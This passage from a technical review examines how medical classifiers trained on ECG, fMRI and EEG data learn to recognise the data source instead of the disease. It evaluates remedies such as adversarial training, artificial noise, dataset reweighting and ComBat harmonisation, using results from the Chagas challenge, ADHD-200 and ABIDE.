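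About half of the drop from the validation score to the test score came from SaMi-Trop 3, where the entry scored exactly 0.050. A model that gives every patient the same probability would also score 0.050, so a technical failure is possible. The entry scored slightly above the median team on the other two datasets, with 0.279 on REDS-II and 0.104 on ELSA-Brasil. If it had matched the median score of 0.236 on SaMi-Trop 3, the team would have averaged 0.206 and finished about 21st.

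Haidamous and colleagues suspect that freezing ECGFounder kept the model from adapting to Brazilian recordings. But the organisers' reference model also used a frozen ECGFounder and averaged 0.242, so freezing alone does not explain the team's result. COME is not an obvious cause either, because the team's hackathon entry used the same algorithm without it and scored only 0.150.

### When source and disease overlap completely

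Team FjordNet applied the same method to data in which the source determined the diagnosis. *Domain-Adversarial Pretrained Encoder for ECG-Based Chagas Disease Screening* (Dong, Bao and colleagues, 2025) left out CODE-15% because its labels were unreliable, so all the positives came from SaMi-Trop and all the negatives from PTB-XL.

Adversarial training can force a model to make errors when prevalence differs between sources. Let p₁ and p₀ be the prevalence in two sources. If the training has removed every trace of the source from the features, the model must call the same share q of recordings positive in both. Its error rate is then at least |p₁ − q| in one source and |q − p₀| in the other, so the two error rates add up to at least p₁ − p₀.

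If a model's features contain no information about the source, its error rates at two sources with disease prevalences of 40% and 2% must total at least 38 percentage points. With prevalences of 100% and 0%, they must total at least 100 points, which is no better than tossing a coin. In that case the features also contain no information about the disease label, so fully successful adversarial training would make diagnosis impossible.

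Dong and colleagues recognised this risk and tried to avoid it by splitting each dataset into normal and abnormal ECGs, so that the diagnosis head had to choose among four classes.

| Class | Source | ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| Chagas, normal ECG | SaMi-Trop | 286 |
| Chagas, abnormal ECG | SaMi-Trop | 1,345 |
| No Chagas, normal ECG | PTB-XL | 9,514 |
| No Chagas, abnormal ECG | PTB-XL | 12,285 |

With the split, the network must tell normal from abnormal ECGs within each dataset, so training favours keeping information about heart abnormalities. But every class still comes from a single source. To tell a normal ECG with Chagas from a normal one without it, the network has to separate SaMi-Trop from PTB-XL, which the reversed gradient penalises. Dong and colleagues limited λ to 0.5, so training probably ended in a compromise between the two goals.

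FjordNet averaged 0.824 in cross-validation but scored 0.173 on the hidden test data and finished 31st. The cross-validation score is hard to interpret. With 1,631 positives among 23,430 recordings, the top 5% of recordings can hold at most 72% of the positives, so the team must have used test folds with a lower prevalence. In any such fold, a model that only recognised the source would achieve the highest possible score. Dong and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the remaining link between source and label, and also point to the shortage of confirmed Chagas cases with normal ECGs.

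### An adversarial entry that did better

In *Two-Stage Domain Adversarial Learning to Identify Chagas Disease from ECG*, Wang, Syversen and colleagues (2025) kept the adversarial training mostly separate from the data in which source and diagnosis overlap. Team CinCo Amigos finished seventh with a score of 0.250.

In their first stage, the team trained the diagnosis head only on CODE-15%, which contains both positives and negatives. They trained the source head to distinguish CODE-15% from several outside ECG collections, whose diagnoses they discarded. Because every diagnosis label came from one dataset, recognising the dataset could not improve the diagnosis, and the adversarial training was less likely to remove signs of disease.

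Wang and colleagues also replaced the reversed gradient with a confusion loss. If d̂ₖ is the probability that the source head gives to source k, the feature network tries to minimise

L_confusion = Σₖ d̂ₖ log d̂ₖ.

The confusion loss is lowest when the source head gives every source the same probability. A reversed gradient instead rewards features that make the source head wrong, even if the head then assigns a high probability to the wrong source.

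The second stage used positives from SaMi-Trop and negatives from PTB-XL and the outside collections, so the source again predicted the diagnosis. In the final entry, the team froze the feature network for this stage and trained only the diagnosis head. This kept the network from learning new features for recognising SaMi-Trop, but the head could still use any that remained.

With SEResNet18, freezing lowered the local score from 0.793 to 0.627 but raised the score on the hidden validation data from 0.231 to 0.338, as would be expected if freezing blocked a shortcut. The results for a larger network were less clear. It scored 0.230 on the validation data when unfrozen, 0.254 when frozen, and 0.294 when the team instead penalised it for drifting from its first-stage features.

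| | DEbuggers | CinCo Amigos | FjordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources the source head had to separate | CODE-15% and PTB-XL, negatives only | CODE-15% and outside collections | SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL |
| Penalty on source features | Reversed gradient, λ up to 1 | Confusion loss, weight 0.8 | Reversed gradient, λ up to 0.5 |
| Network | ECGFounder, frozen | SEResNet18, frozen in second stage | Pretrained transformer, fully trained |
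| Hidden validation | 0.350 | 0.338 | 0.270 |
| REDS-II | 0.279 | 0.339 | 0.246 |
| SaMi-Trop 3 | 0.050 | 0.247 | 0.173 |
| ELSA-Brasil | 0.104 | 0.164 | 0.100 |
| Test average | 0.144 | 0.250 | 0.173 |

CinCo Amigos had the best score of any ranked team on ELSA-Brasil, 0.164, which means it found about 46 of the 280 people with Chagas disease. The next-best ranked teams found 38. The standard error is about six patients, so this lead could be luck. The lead over the median team, which found 28, is harder to attribute to luck, although the best of 40 entries has usually had some.

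These results cannot show what adversarial training contributed. The three entries differ in their networks, training data, labels and preprocessing, and DEbuggers scored higher than CinCo Amigos on the validation data before finishing 27 places lower. Wang and colleagues say that a stronger adversarial signal improved their scores, but every variant they report used adversarial training, and no two variants with scores on the hidden data differ only in the strength of that signal. Submitting the same model several times with the adversarial weight at zero and at its chosen value would have isolated the effect.

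A fourth entry, *Domain-Invariant Representation Learning for Automated Chagas Disease Detection Using 12-Lead ECG Signals*, applied adversarial training to groups found by a clustering algorithm rather than to named datasets. It reports an initial official score of 0.181. These groups may not match the sources, and if they reflect differences in health, the training may suppress signs of disease.

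### Adding artificial mains hum

The winning team, Biomed-Cardio, used a much simpler method against one known clue, mains hum. In *Detecting Chagas Disease Using a Vision Transformer-based ECG Foundation Model*, Van Santvliet, Nguyen and colleagues added artificial hum to half of the training ECGs at random, within 0.2 Hz of either 50 or 60 Hz and at between about 1/30 and 1/1,000 of the signal's power. The added hum was unrelated to the source or the diagnosis, so real hum became a less reliable guide to either.

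The team also cropped each ECG to a random length between 5.65 and 10 seconds, shifted it and padded it with zeros, which partly hid differences in recording length. Resampling the recordings to 100 Hz hid the original sampling rate and should have removed most of the spectrum above 50 Hz.

The effect of the artificial hum is uncertain because the paper does not state whether the team added it before or after resampling. If they added it before, a standard low-pass filter would have removed most of the 60 Hz part. If they added it after, it would have appeared as a 40 Hz ripple, because 100 samples per second cannot represent 60 Hz.

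The entry scored 0.490 in cross-validation, 0.445 on the hidden validation data and 0.323 on the test data. An early version with cropping and shifting, but without the added hum, had scored 0.395 on the validation data. The gain of 0.050 was nearly twice the gain on the training data, as one would expect from a change that discourages shortcuts. But the team had also made other changes that could have produced the same pattern, including softer labels for CODE-15%, which set self-reported positives to 0.8 and negatives to 0.2.

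The method works only against clues that somebody has identified and can imitate, so it does not address unknown differences like those between the Danish and British cohorts. However, it carries little risk of removing signs of disease.

### Rejecting features that differ between sources

Dupont and Povinelli (Team Blue and Gold) tried to find unreliable features by testing them one at a time. After suppressing mains hum, they trained a small decision tree on each remaining feature. They compared the tree's errors on positives in SaMi-Trop with its errors on positives in CODE-15%, and its errors on negatives in PTB-XL with its errors on negatives in CODE-15%. They rejected the feature if the errors followed different distributions.

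Comparing patients with the same diagnosis keeps a feature from failing the test merely because one dataset contains more Chagas cases. But the Chagas-positive patients in SaMi-Trop all have cardiomyopathy, while those in CODE-15% only reported having the infection. A good marker of heart damage would therefore differ between the two groups and might fail the test.

The team used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The samples are so large that, if the team used all the recordings, a gap of about 4 percentage points between the positives, or 1 point between the negatives, would be significant at the 5% level. A limit on the size of the gap would have been more useful than a significance test.

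A tree that used only spectral features scored 0.091, and one that also used hand-designed ECG measurements scored 0.150 on the hidden validation data. The final test score was 0.112, which put the team 36th. Most higher-ranked teams used deep networks trained on the waveform, so the low score may be due more to the simple model than to rejecting features.

### Changing which datasets the model learns from

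Some teams changed the composition of the training data. *Biomarker-Based Pretraining for Chagas Disease Screening in Electrocardiograms* (Stenhede and Ranjbar, 2026) describes the entry of team Ahus AIM, which finished fifth with a score of 0.269. The team first trained a network to predict blood test results from ECGs recorded in Boston, then trained it to detect Chagas disease using only the two Brazilian datasets.

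Leaving out PTB-XL keeps a model from learning that German recordings are always negative, but the published counts suggest that this removes only a small part of the shortcut. The source-only AUROC falls from 0.63 to 0.60, and a model that recognised SaMi-Trop would still place 24% of cases in the top 5%. The pretraining may have contributed more to the good result, but the team did not test it separately on the hidden data.

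Team CAUETUMN kept all three datasets but multiplied part of each ECG's error by a factor for its dataset, to make the model rely more on trustworthy labels (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *ResNet-BiGRU with Conditioned Query-Based Cross-Attention and Weighted Loss*). In the final model, the factor was 0.8 for CODE-15%, 2.5 for SaMi-Trop and 7.5 for PTB-XL.

Giving more weight to an all-positive and an all-negative dataset also makes the source more predictive of the label. With the team's final weights, the source-only AUROC of the training data rises from 0.63 to about 0.72. Their earlier models used only a tenth of CODE-15%, which gives a source-only AUROC of about 0.91. When the team switched to the weighted full dataset, the score on the hidden validation data rose from 0.317 to 0.347. The weaker shortcut and the additional recordings could both have contributed.

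Im and colleagues also show that local test scores can be misleading. Their final model scored 0.880 on held-out ECGs from SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL alone, and 0.512 when the test set included CODE-15%. On the hidden test data it scored 0.218 and finished 17th.

### Why stratified splits do not remove the link

Team ElectroDoChagas stratified its training, validation and test splits by database, age, sex and diagnosis, to give each split the same mix of these characteristics. Sanchez, Perez-Herrero and colleagues write in *A ResNet with CBAM Attention Module Ensemble to Detect Chagas Disease* that they did this to prevent models from exploiting artefacts of the source.

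Stratified splits cannot keep a model from using the source. If SaMi-Trop makes up 0.5% of the pool, it also makes up 0.5% of each part, and in each part all of its ECGs are positive and all PTB-XL ECGs are negative. A model can therefore use this shortcut on the test part too, as it can with a random split. Stratifying does make the parts more alike, which reduces chance variation in the score.

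Removing the link between source and label requires equal prevalence in each source, which no resampling of these two datasets can achieve. A team would have to train on CODE-15% alone or find more data.

Sanchez and colleagues scored 0.361 locally and 0.351 on the hidden REDS-II validation data, and took the close match as a sign that their procedure gave a good estimate. But many REDS-II patients had symptoms, so the cases there may be easier to detect than those in CODE-15%, which could have offset the loss of a shortcut and made the two scores agree. On the three test datasets the team scored 0.268, 0.278 and 0.104, an average of 0.217, and tied for 18th.

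| Team | Remedy | Local score | Hidden validation | Hidden test | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomed-Cardio | Artificial mains hum | 0.490 | 0.445 | 0.323 | 1 |
| Ahus AIM | PTB-XL left out | 0.439 | 0.412 | 0.269 | 5 |
| CAUETUMN | Errors weighted by dataset | 0.512 | 0.347 | 0.218 | 17 |
| ElectroDoChagas | Stratified splits | 0.361 | 0.351 | 0.217 | 18 |
| Blue and Gold | Feature rejection | – | 0.150 | 0.112 | 36 |

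The teams' ranking is not a ranking of how well their remedies worked, for the same reasons as with the adversarial entries. The two highest-placed teams here had both pretrained their networks on several hundred thousand ECGs, which may have contributed more to their placement than anything they did about the source.

### Testing the same network with and without a remedy

In a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Enhancing Cross-Hospital Generalizability of Deep Learning Models in ECG Classification*, Bektanov (2025) made the controlled comparison that the challenge entries lack. The thesis used the same five public collections as Leinonen and colleagues. Bektanov trained one type of residual network in three separate ways, using ordinary training, domain-adversarial training and a method called MixStyle, and measured macro-AUROC on a source left out of training.

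MixStyle tries to make source signatures unreliable by blending them. It assumes that a source shows mainly in the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the signals inside the network. For a recording x and a partner x′ from another source, it first standardises the signals from x, then gives them a new spread and mean:

new σ = m·σ(x) + (1 − m)·σ(x′)

new μ = m·μ(x) + (1 − m)·μ(x′)

The mixing share m is a random number between 0 and 1. The mixed example keeps the diagnosis of x, so the network should learn not to depend on the mean and spread. Unlike adversarial training, MixStyle needs no source head.

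Domain-adversarial training modestly improved the AUROC on unseen sources in several cases, mainly when the held-out source was CPSC or Shandong. MixStyle brought no improvement. Source signatures in ECGs may lie more in the shape and frequencies of the signal than in its mean and spread, though the thesis does not establish this. Bektanov concludes that adversarial training may be useful but is not a solution by itself. Bektanov also varied λ, the batch size, the learning rate and the amount of training data. With so many comparisons, a few small gains could arise by chance.

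The conditions were also more favorable than in the Chagas challenge. Prevalence differs widely among the five collections, but most of the diagnoses occur in all of them, so a network can discard much of the source signature and still learn to recognize the diagnoses.

Choosing λ remained a problem. Bektanov suggests that the usual method, picking the value that scores best on validation data, may fail because those data come from the same sources as the training data. Relying on the source does not lower a model's validation score, so this method may select too small a λ. Holding out one more source to choose λ would avoid this, but would leave only three of the five collections for training.

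## Functional MRI of ADHD and autism: predicting diagnosis from the site alone

Researchers have trained models to predict attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) using ADHD-200 and autism using ABIDE, two public collections of brain scans. The source here is the site, the centre that contributed the scan. A classifier can recognise the site in both collections. The share of participants with the diagnosis varies widely between sites in ADHD-200 but much less in ABIDE, so knowing the site should help far more in predicting ADHD than autism.

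### From brain scans to time series

Most of these scans are resting-state, meaning the person lies in the scanner without doing a task. Each scan becomes one time series per brain region, with one value per whole-brain image. The interval between images is the repetition time. Many studies then calculate functional connectivity, the correlation between the time series of each pair of regions. With 116 regions, that gives 116 × 115 / 2 = 6,670 correlations per person.

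The repetition time limits how fast a fluctuation a scan can capture, as the sampling rate does in an ECG. *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism* (Sen, Borle and colleagues, 2018) reports repetition times from 1.5 to 3 seconds in ADHD-200 and from 1 to 3 seconds in ABIDE. At 3 seconds, a scan misses any fluctuation faster than one cycle every 6 seconds. The number of images per person ranges from 76 to 261 in ADHD-200, and each site chose its own scanner and settings.

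The ADHD-200 sites also gave participants different instructions. According to *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects* (Olivetti, Greiner and Avesani, 2012), some sites asked participants to close their eyes and others asked them to keep their eyes open, in some cases while looking at a cross.

The participants differ as well. The table uses counts from *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) for the 760 ADHD-200 participants left after quality control. The paper treats Peking University's three batches as separate sites.

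| Site | People | Mean age | Male | With ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York University | 214 | 11.7 | 64% | 54% |
| Peking 2 | 67 | 12.1 | 99% | 52% |
| Oregon | 79 | 8.8 | 56% | 47% |
| Peking 3 | 42 | 13.2 | 100% | 45% |
| NeuroIMAGE | 42 | 16.8 | 60% | 45% |
| Peking 1 | 85 | 11.2 | 40% | 28% |
| Kennedy Krieger | 83 | 10.2 | 55% | 27% |
| Pittsburgh | 89 | 15.1 | 52% | 0% |
| Washington University | 59 | 11.6 | 54% | 0% |

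By these counts, ranking people by site alone gives an AUROC of 0.73 for ADHD. But knowing the site raises accuracy only from 64.2%, when predicting that everyone is a control, to 67.0%, when predicting the more common diagnosis at each site. The two rules differ only at New York University and Peking 2, where slightly more than half of the participants have ADHD.

In ABIDE, 499 of 1,029 participants are autistic, and the share ranges from 39% to 64% across 17 sites. Tao and colleagues found no significant difference in these shares. Predicting diagnosis from the site alone gives an AUROC of 0.57 and an accuracy of 55.2%, compared with 51.5% for always guessing "control". Some of this small advantage is probably due to chance, because many sites have fewer than 50 people.

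Age also varies by site in ADHD-200. *A Wavelet-Based Framework for Mapping Long Memory in Resting-State fMRI* (2025) concludes that the data cannot reliably separate the effects of age from those of site. A site signature in this collection may therefore come partly from the children's ages rather than the scanner.

### The competition entry that used no scans

In 2011, the organisers of ADHD-200 held a competition to classify people from the scans as controls or as having one of two types of ADHD. The most accurate of the 21 teams did not use the scans. *ADHD-200 Global Competition* (Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, 2012) describes their logistic classifier, which used site, age, sex, handedness and IQ scores and was right 62.5% of the time. The best entry based on images reached 60.5%, and always guessing "control" would have reached 55.0%.

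Brown and colleagues did not separate the contribution of the site from that of the other variables. Sex must have helped the prediction too, because boys made up 82% of the children with the combined type of ADHD in the training data but only 52% of the controls. Still, the result shows that an image-based model could have matched the best imaging entry just by picking up the children's personal characteristics and where they were scanned.

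### Repeated people and shared sites: the 2012 study

Olivetti and colleagues used the same collection to measure how much batch effects inflate cross-validation. They distinguished two levels.

Under a random split, a classifier can identify the site from its signature in the recordings and predict the diagnosis from that site's share of patients. It can also recognise individual participants. Some sites scanned a participant up to six times, so the 923 participants supplied 1,339 functional recordings. A classifier trained on one recording of a child can recognise the child in another and predict the same diagnosis.

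The team described each scan by its distances to 40 reference scans and classified it with a large set of randomised decision trees. They compared three kinds of cross-validation:

1. They split the recordings at random, so that both people and sites could appear on both sides.
2. They split by person, with only one recording of each person in the test set.
3. They held out one whole site at a time, again with one recording per person.

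The next table gives the results for the four most informative inputs combined: personal characteristics, structural MRI, a functional measure of how closely signals from neighbouring points in the brain fluctuate together, and codes for the site and the person.

| Cross-validation | Accuracy | Mean of sensitivity and specificity | Log Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of recordings | 80% | 78% | 147.8 |
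| Split by person | 67% | 64% | 24.5 |
| Leave-source-out | 50% | 46% | 0.04 |

The Bayes factor compares the hypothesis that the predictions depend on the true diagnosis with the hypothesis that they do not. If its logarithm is near zero, the data support neither hypothesis over the other. Always guessing "control" would score 61% in the first column and 50% in the second, so at a new site the model did no better than guessing.

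The fall from 80% to 67% probably overstates the effect of repeated scans in an ordinary study, because the team gave the classifier a code for each person. With structural MRI as the only input, accuracy fell from 66% to 61% and then to 56%. With the functional measure alone, it fell from 66% to 65% and then to 56%.

The classifier trained on site and person codes was also an early site-only diagnostic model. When the team split the data by person, the codes for people in the test set were new to the classifier, so only the site codes could help. It scored 64%, about the same as with the best scan-based input. At an unseen site, it scored 50%.

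Holding out a site can also lower accuracy for a reason unrelated to scanners. When New York University is held out, the training data contain a smaller share of patients, so the model is more likely to predict "control" at the site with the most patients. This may explain part of the drop below 61%. Olivetti and colleagues also caution that their results apply to one representation of the scans and one classifier, and do not prove that the scans contain no information about ADHD.

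### The 2018 site-only model

Sen and colleagues looked for the same shortcut by training a linear model only on each person's site. They compared it with their main model, a linear classifier that combined texture features from structural MRI with features from functional MRI.

| Input | ADHD-200 | ABIDE |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess "control") | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Site only | 66.0% | 55.0% |
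| Functional MRI only | 64.9% | 62.3% |
| Structural and functional MRI | 67.4% | 64.3% |

The paper describes the scores from the scans as "much higher" than those from the site for both disorders. That is fair for autism, where the gap is 9.3 percentage points, or about 29 of the 311 people in the held-out test set. For ADHD the gap is 1.4 points, which is two or three people in a test set of 171 and smaller than the accuracy's standard error of about 3.6 points. The version that used only functional MRI scored slightly below the site-only model.

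The team trained a classifier to identify the site from the functional MRI features, and it was right 92% of the time. The features therefore contained information about the site, although the ADHD model's near-tie with the source-only baseline does not prove that the model recognised the site.

Sen and colleagues also tried removing the first few principal components of the functional scans, the directions in which the scans varied most. These components accounted for most of the variation between sites, but the diagnostic model lost its predictive quality without them. They infer that the same components matter for detecting disease. At least for ADHD, though, the model would also have lost its predictive quality if it had been relying on the site.

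### Testing on site-balanced data

In a second, more direct test, Sen and colleagues drew new test sets from the held-out data, with patients making up about half of the people at each site. The models they had already trained scored 69.9% for ADHD and 63.5% for autism, not significantly different from their original scores.

This is better evidence than the comparison with the site-only model, because the site alone would score only 50% on balanced data. The ADHD model must therefore have used something else. The site may still have contributed, since the test was small. Based on Brown and colleagues' counts for the same held-out data, a fully balanced set could have had at most 120 people. The 95% margin of error is then at least 8 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a moderate drop.

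The test also treated Peking's three batches as one site. If the batches differ in both their signatures and their shares of patients, as the table of sites suggests for the training data, balancing Peking as a whole still lets a classifier predict diagnosis from the batch. The test did not balance age or sex within each site either.

Sen and colleagues illustrate the danger with Oregon, where a model might call everyone a control because only 6 of the 34 people in the held-out data had ADHD. They report 68% accuracy there as reassurance. But nearly half of the Oregon children in the training data had ADHD, so a model had little reason to learn to do this.

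Neither test used an unseen site. For autism, Sen and colleagues cite an earlier study that trained on 15 sites and tested on the sixteenth, repeating this for each site. Its accuracy averaged 66.8%, which suggests that autism models detect something beyond the site. The 2012 leave-source-out results suggest the opposite for ADHD, though they come from a different model.

### Site and diagnosis in foundation-model embeddings

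Tao and colleagues asked whether newer models avoid the problem. They studied two brain foundation models, large networks pretrained on many scans for a range of later tasks. BrainLM takes the time series of 424 brain regions as input and was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of them. SwiFT takes the full sequence of three-dimensional images and was pretrained by contrasting examples with one another.

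The team kept both networks fixed, turned each person's scan into an embedding, reduced it to 20 principal components and trained probes to predict the site and the diagnosis. They did the same with ordinary functional connectivity. Besides ADHD-200 and ABIDE, they used FBIRN, a seven-site schizophrenia study with a standardised protocol. The table shows the accuracy of their logistic regression probes, with baselines derived from their counts.

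| Dataset | Input | Site | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD-200 | BrainLM | 93.9% | 65.4% |
| | SwiFT | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| | Connectivity | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| | *Largest site / site-only diagnosis* | *28.2%* | *67.0%* |
| ABIDE | BrainLM | 84.5% | 52.1% |
| | SwiFT | 88.7% | 47.9% |
| | Connectivity | 67.3% | 64.1% |
| | *Largest site / site-only diagnosis* | *17.0%* | *55.2%* |
| FBIRN | BrainLM | 54.6% | 48.5% |
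| | SwiFT | 44.3% | 65.0% |
| | Connectivity | 34.0% | 74.2% |
| | *Largest site / site-only diagnosis* | *19.0%* | *51.7%* |

The embeddings identify the site more accurately than connectivity does in all three datasets. The diagnosis results fit the idea that a shortcut requires both an identifiable site and case rates that differ between sites. In ABIDE, both embeddings identify the site, but the site only weakly predicts autism, and the probes predict diagnosis no better than chance. In ADHD-200, the site is more predictive of diagnosis, and the probes score close to the site-only baseline. The SwiFT probe scores 3 points above that baseline, which is about one standard error for the 228 people in the test set.

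The ABIDE results also suggest that pretraining lost useful information, or at least left it outside the 20 components. A classifier using plain connectivity detected autism in the same people with 64.1% accuracy.

### Comparing variance with PERMANOVA

Probes show whether information is present, but not how much of an embedding it occupies. Tao and colleagues measured this with PERMANOVA (permutational multivariate analysis of variance), which tests whether people in the same group have more similar embeddings than people in different groups.

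The method starts with the squared distance between every pair of embeddings. Adding these up and dividing by the number of people N gives the total variation. Doing the same inside each group, with the group's own size as the divisor, and adding the results gives the variation within groups. The remainder is the variation between groups. With g groups, the test statistic is

pseudo-F = [between / (g − 1)] / [within / (N − g)].

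If the groups do not differ, the value should be near 1. To test whether a larger value could be due to chance, the method shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates the value each time.

Pseudo-F values for site and diagnosis are hard to compare directly because ADHD-200 has nine sites but only two diagnostic groups. Converting them into shares of the total variation makes the comparison fairer. The shares below come from the published values and assume that the analysis included every participant.

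| Dataset | Input | Pseudo-F, site | Pseudo-F, diagnosis | Variation due to site | Variation due to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD-200 | BrainLM | 523.8 | 26.4 | 85% | 3.4% |
| | SwiFT | 131.9 | 6.5 | 58% | 0.8% |
| | Connectivity | 29.7 | 11.8 | 24% | 1.5% |
| ABIDE | BrainLM | 441.6 | 0.4 | 87% | under 0.1% |
| | SwiFT | 109.3 | 0.4 | 63% | under 0.1% |
| | Connectivity | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7% | 0.4% |
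| FBIRN | BrainLM | 717.4 | 0.2 | 93% | under 0.1% |
| | SwiFT | 6.8 | 8.2 | 11% | 2.5% |
| | Connectivity | 1.7 | 12.5 | 3% | 3.8% |

Site consistently accounts for most of the variation in BrainLM's embeddings. Part of the 3.4% of variation attributed to ADHD may also come from site, since patients and controls are unevenly spread across sites.

In FBIRN, site accounts for 93% of the variation in BrainLM's embeddings, yet a probe identifies the site correctly only 55% of the time. Tao and colleagues found that one site, the only one with a particular General Electric scanner and a spiral scanning pattern, lies far from the rest. One distant site can account for most of the variation while the other six remain hard to tell apart. Conversely, a probe may detect a diagnosis from a direction in the embeddings that contributes almost nothing to the total variation.

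### The three Peking batches

The three Peking batches formed separate clusters in the embeddings, and the third was the most distinct. Tao and colleagues state that all three came from identical scanners with identical settings, and conclude that the models capture subtle differences between batches.

*Inconsistency in Abnormal Brain Activity across Cohorts of ADHD-200* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study, contradicts that description. It reports that Peking 1 and Peking 2 came from the same scanner with slightly different settings, and that Peking 3 came from another scanner. All three had a repetition time of 2 seconds, but the image slices were 3.5, 3.0 and 4.5 millimetres thick, respectively. Peking 2 and Peking 3 consist almost entirely of boys, and Peking 3 is the oldest group. Differences in the scanner, the slice thickness or the children themselves could therefore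 explain the separation of Peking 3.

The batches still show that data under one institution's name can come from several sources. Wang and colleagues also compared age-matched boys with and without ADHD within each batch. The differences they found in brain activity were highly inconsistent, even across the three Peking batches. Each group had only 15 to 28 boys, so chance may account for much of the inconsistency.

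### Four controlled settings

Tao and colleagues then varied the link between site and diagnosis by choosing which participants to include. These are the results for SwiFT with Peking 1 and Kennedy Krieger, two ADHD-200 sites.

| Setting | Participants | Predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one site | Everyone at Peking 1 | Diagnosis | 76.9% |
| | Everyone at Kennedy Krieger | Diagnosis | 72.0% |
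| Two sites pooled | Everyone at both | Diagnosis | 60.8% |
| Site and diagnosis confounded | Controls from one, patients from the other | Both at once | 100% |
| Site only | Controls from both, or patients from both | Site | 100% |

In the confounded setting, "patient" and "scanned at Kennedy Krieger" describe the same people, so a classifier trained to recognise one is also trained to recognise the other. Swapping the sites, so that the patients came from Peking 1, also gave 100%. In the site-only setting, where diagnosis was held constant, the classifier still identified the site perfectly, so it could have reached the perfect scores in the confounded setting without any information about ADHD.

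The other two settings are less informative. About 72% of the participants at Peking 1 and 73% at Kennedy Krieger are controls, so always guessing "control" would score nearly as well as SwiFT did within each site. Tao and colleagues note that pooling the two sites lowered accuracy, but the test sets had only about 25 people per site, and the classifier showed little sign of having learned to detect ADHD at either one.

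A further test would have been to train a classifier on Peking controls and Kennedy Krieger patients, then test it on Peking patients and Kennedy Krieger controls. If the classifier relied only on the site, it would misdiagnose every test subject.

Complete confounding can arise when a team draws its patients and controls from different centres. *Learning beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* (2026) avoids it in ABIDE by keeping only ten sites, each with enough people in both groups. The same rule would exclude Pittsburgh and Washington University from ADHD-200, but the share of participants with ADHD would still range from 27% at Kennedy Krieger to 54% at New York University.

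### ComBat and what remained afterwards

Harmonisation means adjusting data after collection to make sources more alike. The most common method in brain imaging is ComBat, which came from gene-expression research. It shifts and rescales each feature separately at each site. As *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* sets out, the model for the value y of one feature in person j at site i is

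y_ij = α + X_ij β + γ_i + δ_i ε_ij.

Here α is the overall average, X_ij β is the effect of characteristics worth preserving, such as age, γ_i is the site's shift, δ_i is its scale, and ε_ij is what remains for the individual. The harmonised value is

(y_ij − α − X_ij β − γ_i) / δ_i + α + X_ij β.

Suppose a connectivity value averages 0.30 overall but 0.40 at one site, where the spread is twice as large as elsewhere. A person there with a value of 0.60 is 0.20 above the site's average. ComBat halves that distance to 0.10 and adds it to the overall average, which gives 0.40. Estimates from small sites are unreliable, so ComBat uses empirical Bayes to pull each feature's site estimates towards those of the other features.

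Tao and colleagues applied ComBat to the embeddings and to connectivity, then repeated the predictions. They used a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries between groups, as well as logistic regression, which can only draw flat ones. These are the accuracies for ADHD-200 before and after ComBat.

| Input | Site, logistic regression | Site, curved boundaries | Diagnosis, logistic regression |
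|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 73.7% → 19.7% | 69.3% → 34.7% | 66.2% → 63.6% |
| BrainLM | 93.9% → 27.2% | 89.9% → 64.0% | 65.4% → 65.4% |
| SwiFT | 88.6% → 31.1% | 85.1% → 52.2% | 70.2% → 60.1% |

After ComBat, logistic regression identified the site about as accurately as always guessing New York University, which would be right 28.2% of the time. By that measure, ComBat removed almost all of the site signature. But the more flexible classifier, using BrainLM's embeddings, still identified the site for 64.0% of people. In ABIDE, its accuracy rose from 60.8% before ComBat to 67.0% after.

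ComBat gives every site the same average on every feature, which leaves a linear classifier little information for identifying the site. But it corrects each feature separately, so sites can still differ in how features vary together or in the shape of their distributions. A nonlinear classifier can use those differences, and so can a deep diagnostic network.

Checks based only on averages will therefore tend to suggest that harmonization has worked. *ComBat Harmonization With and Without Empirical Bayes Estimation for Resting-State Functional Connectivity*, a study of children with mild brain injuries, found significant site effects in every connectivity measure before ComBat and in none afterwards. It tested each measure separately, so the measures combined could still identify the site.

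Tao and colleagues describe diagnosis prediction as essentially unaffected by ComBat. That holds for BrainLM, but SwiFT's accuracy with logistic regression fell by 10 points, to below the 64.2% that always guessing "control" would achieve. With a classifier that allows curved boundaries, it fell by less than 3 points. SwiFT's score before ComBat may have depended partly on the site, or ComBat may have removed real signs of ADHD. The latter can happen when patients are concentrated at certain sites and diagnosis is not among the characteristics ComBat is set to preserve.

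*TSCNet*, a recent network for classifying ABIDE and ADHD-200 scans, includes diagnosis in its harmonisation formula, along with age and sex. This protects real differences between patients and controls, but the formula then needs each person's diagnosis to calculate their harmonised features. If a team harmonises everyone before splitting the data, the test features already contain information about the diagnoses the classifier is meant to predict. A new patient also has no diagnosis to enter into the formula.

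## Parkinson's disease EEG: recognisable cohorts and transfer between them

Some sources in ADHD-200 and the Chagas challenge contained only patients or only controls, which made it hard to tell whether a model recognised the disease or the source. In *Robust and Clinically Reliable EEG Biomarkers*, Rasmussen, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined five Parkinson's disease EEG cohorts that each included both patients and controls, which makes disease and source easier to separate. A classifier could easily tell the cohorts apart, but diagnostic models trained on some of them still detected the disease moderately well in others.

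Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, which leads to tremor, stiffness and slow movement. It also changes the resting EEG. *MambaPD* (Zulfiqar, 2026) lists a weaker, slower alpha rhythm (8–13 Hz) and stronger slow waves among the typical changes.

### Five cohorts and their recordings

A source here is a cohort from one American institution. The counts are for the 285 people left after processing.

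| Cohort | Patients | Controls | Electrodes | Samples per second | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | 27 | 29 | 64 | 500 | Closed, then open |
| Iowa | 81 | 41 | 64 | 500 | Open |
| San Diego | 15 | 16 | 32 | 512 | Open |
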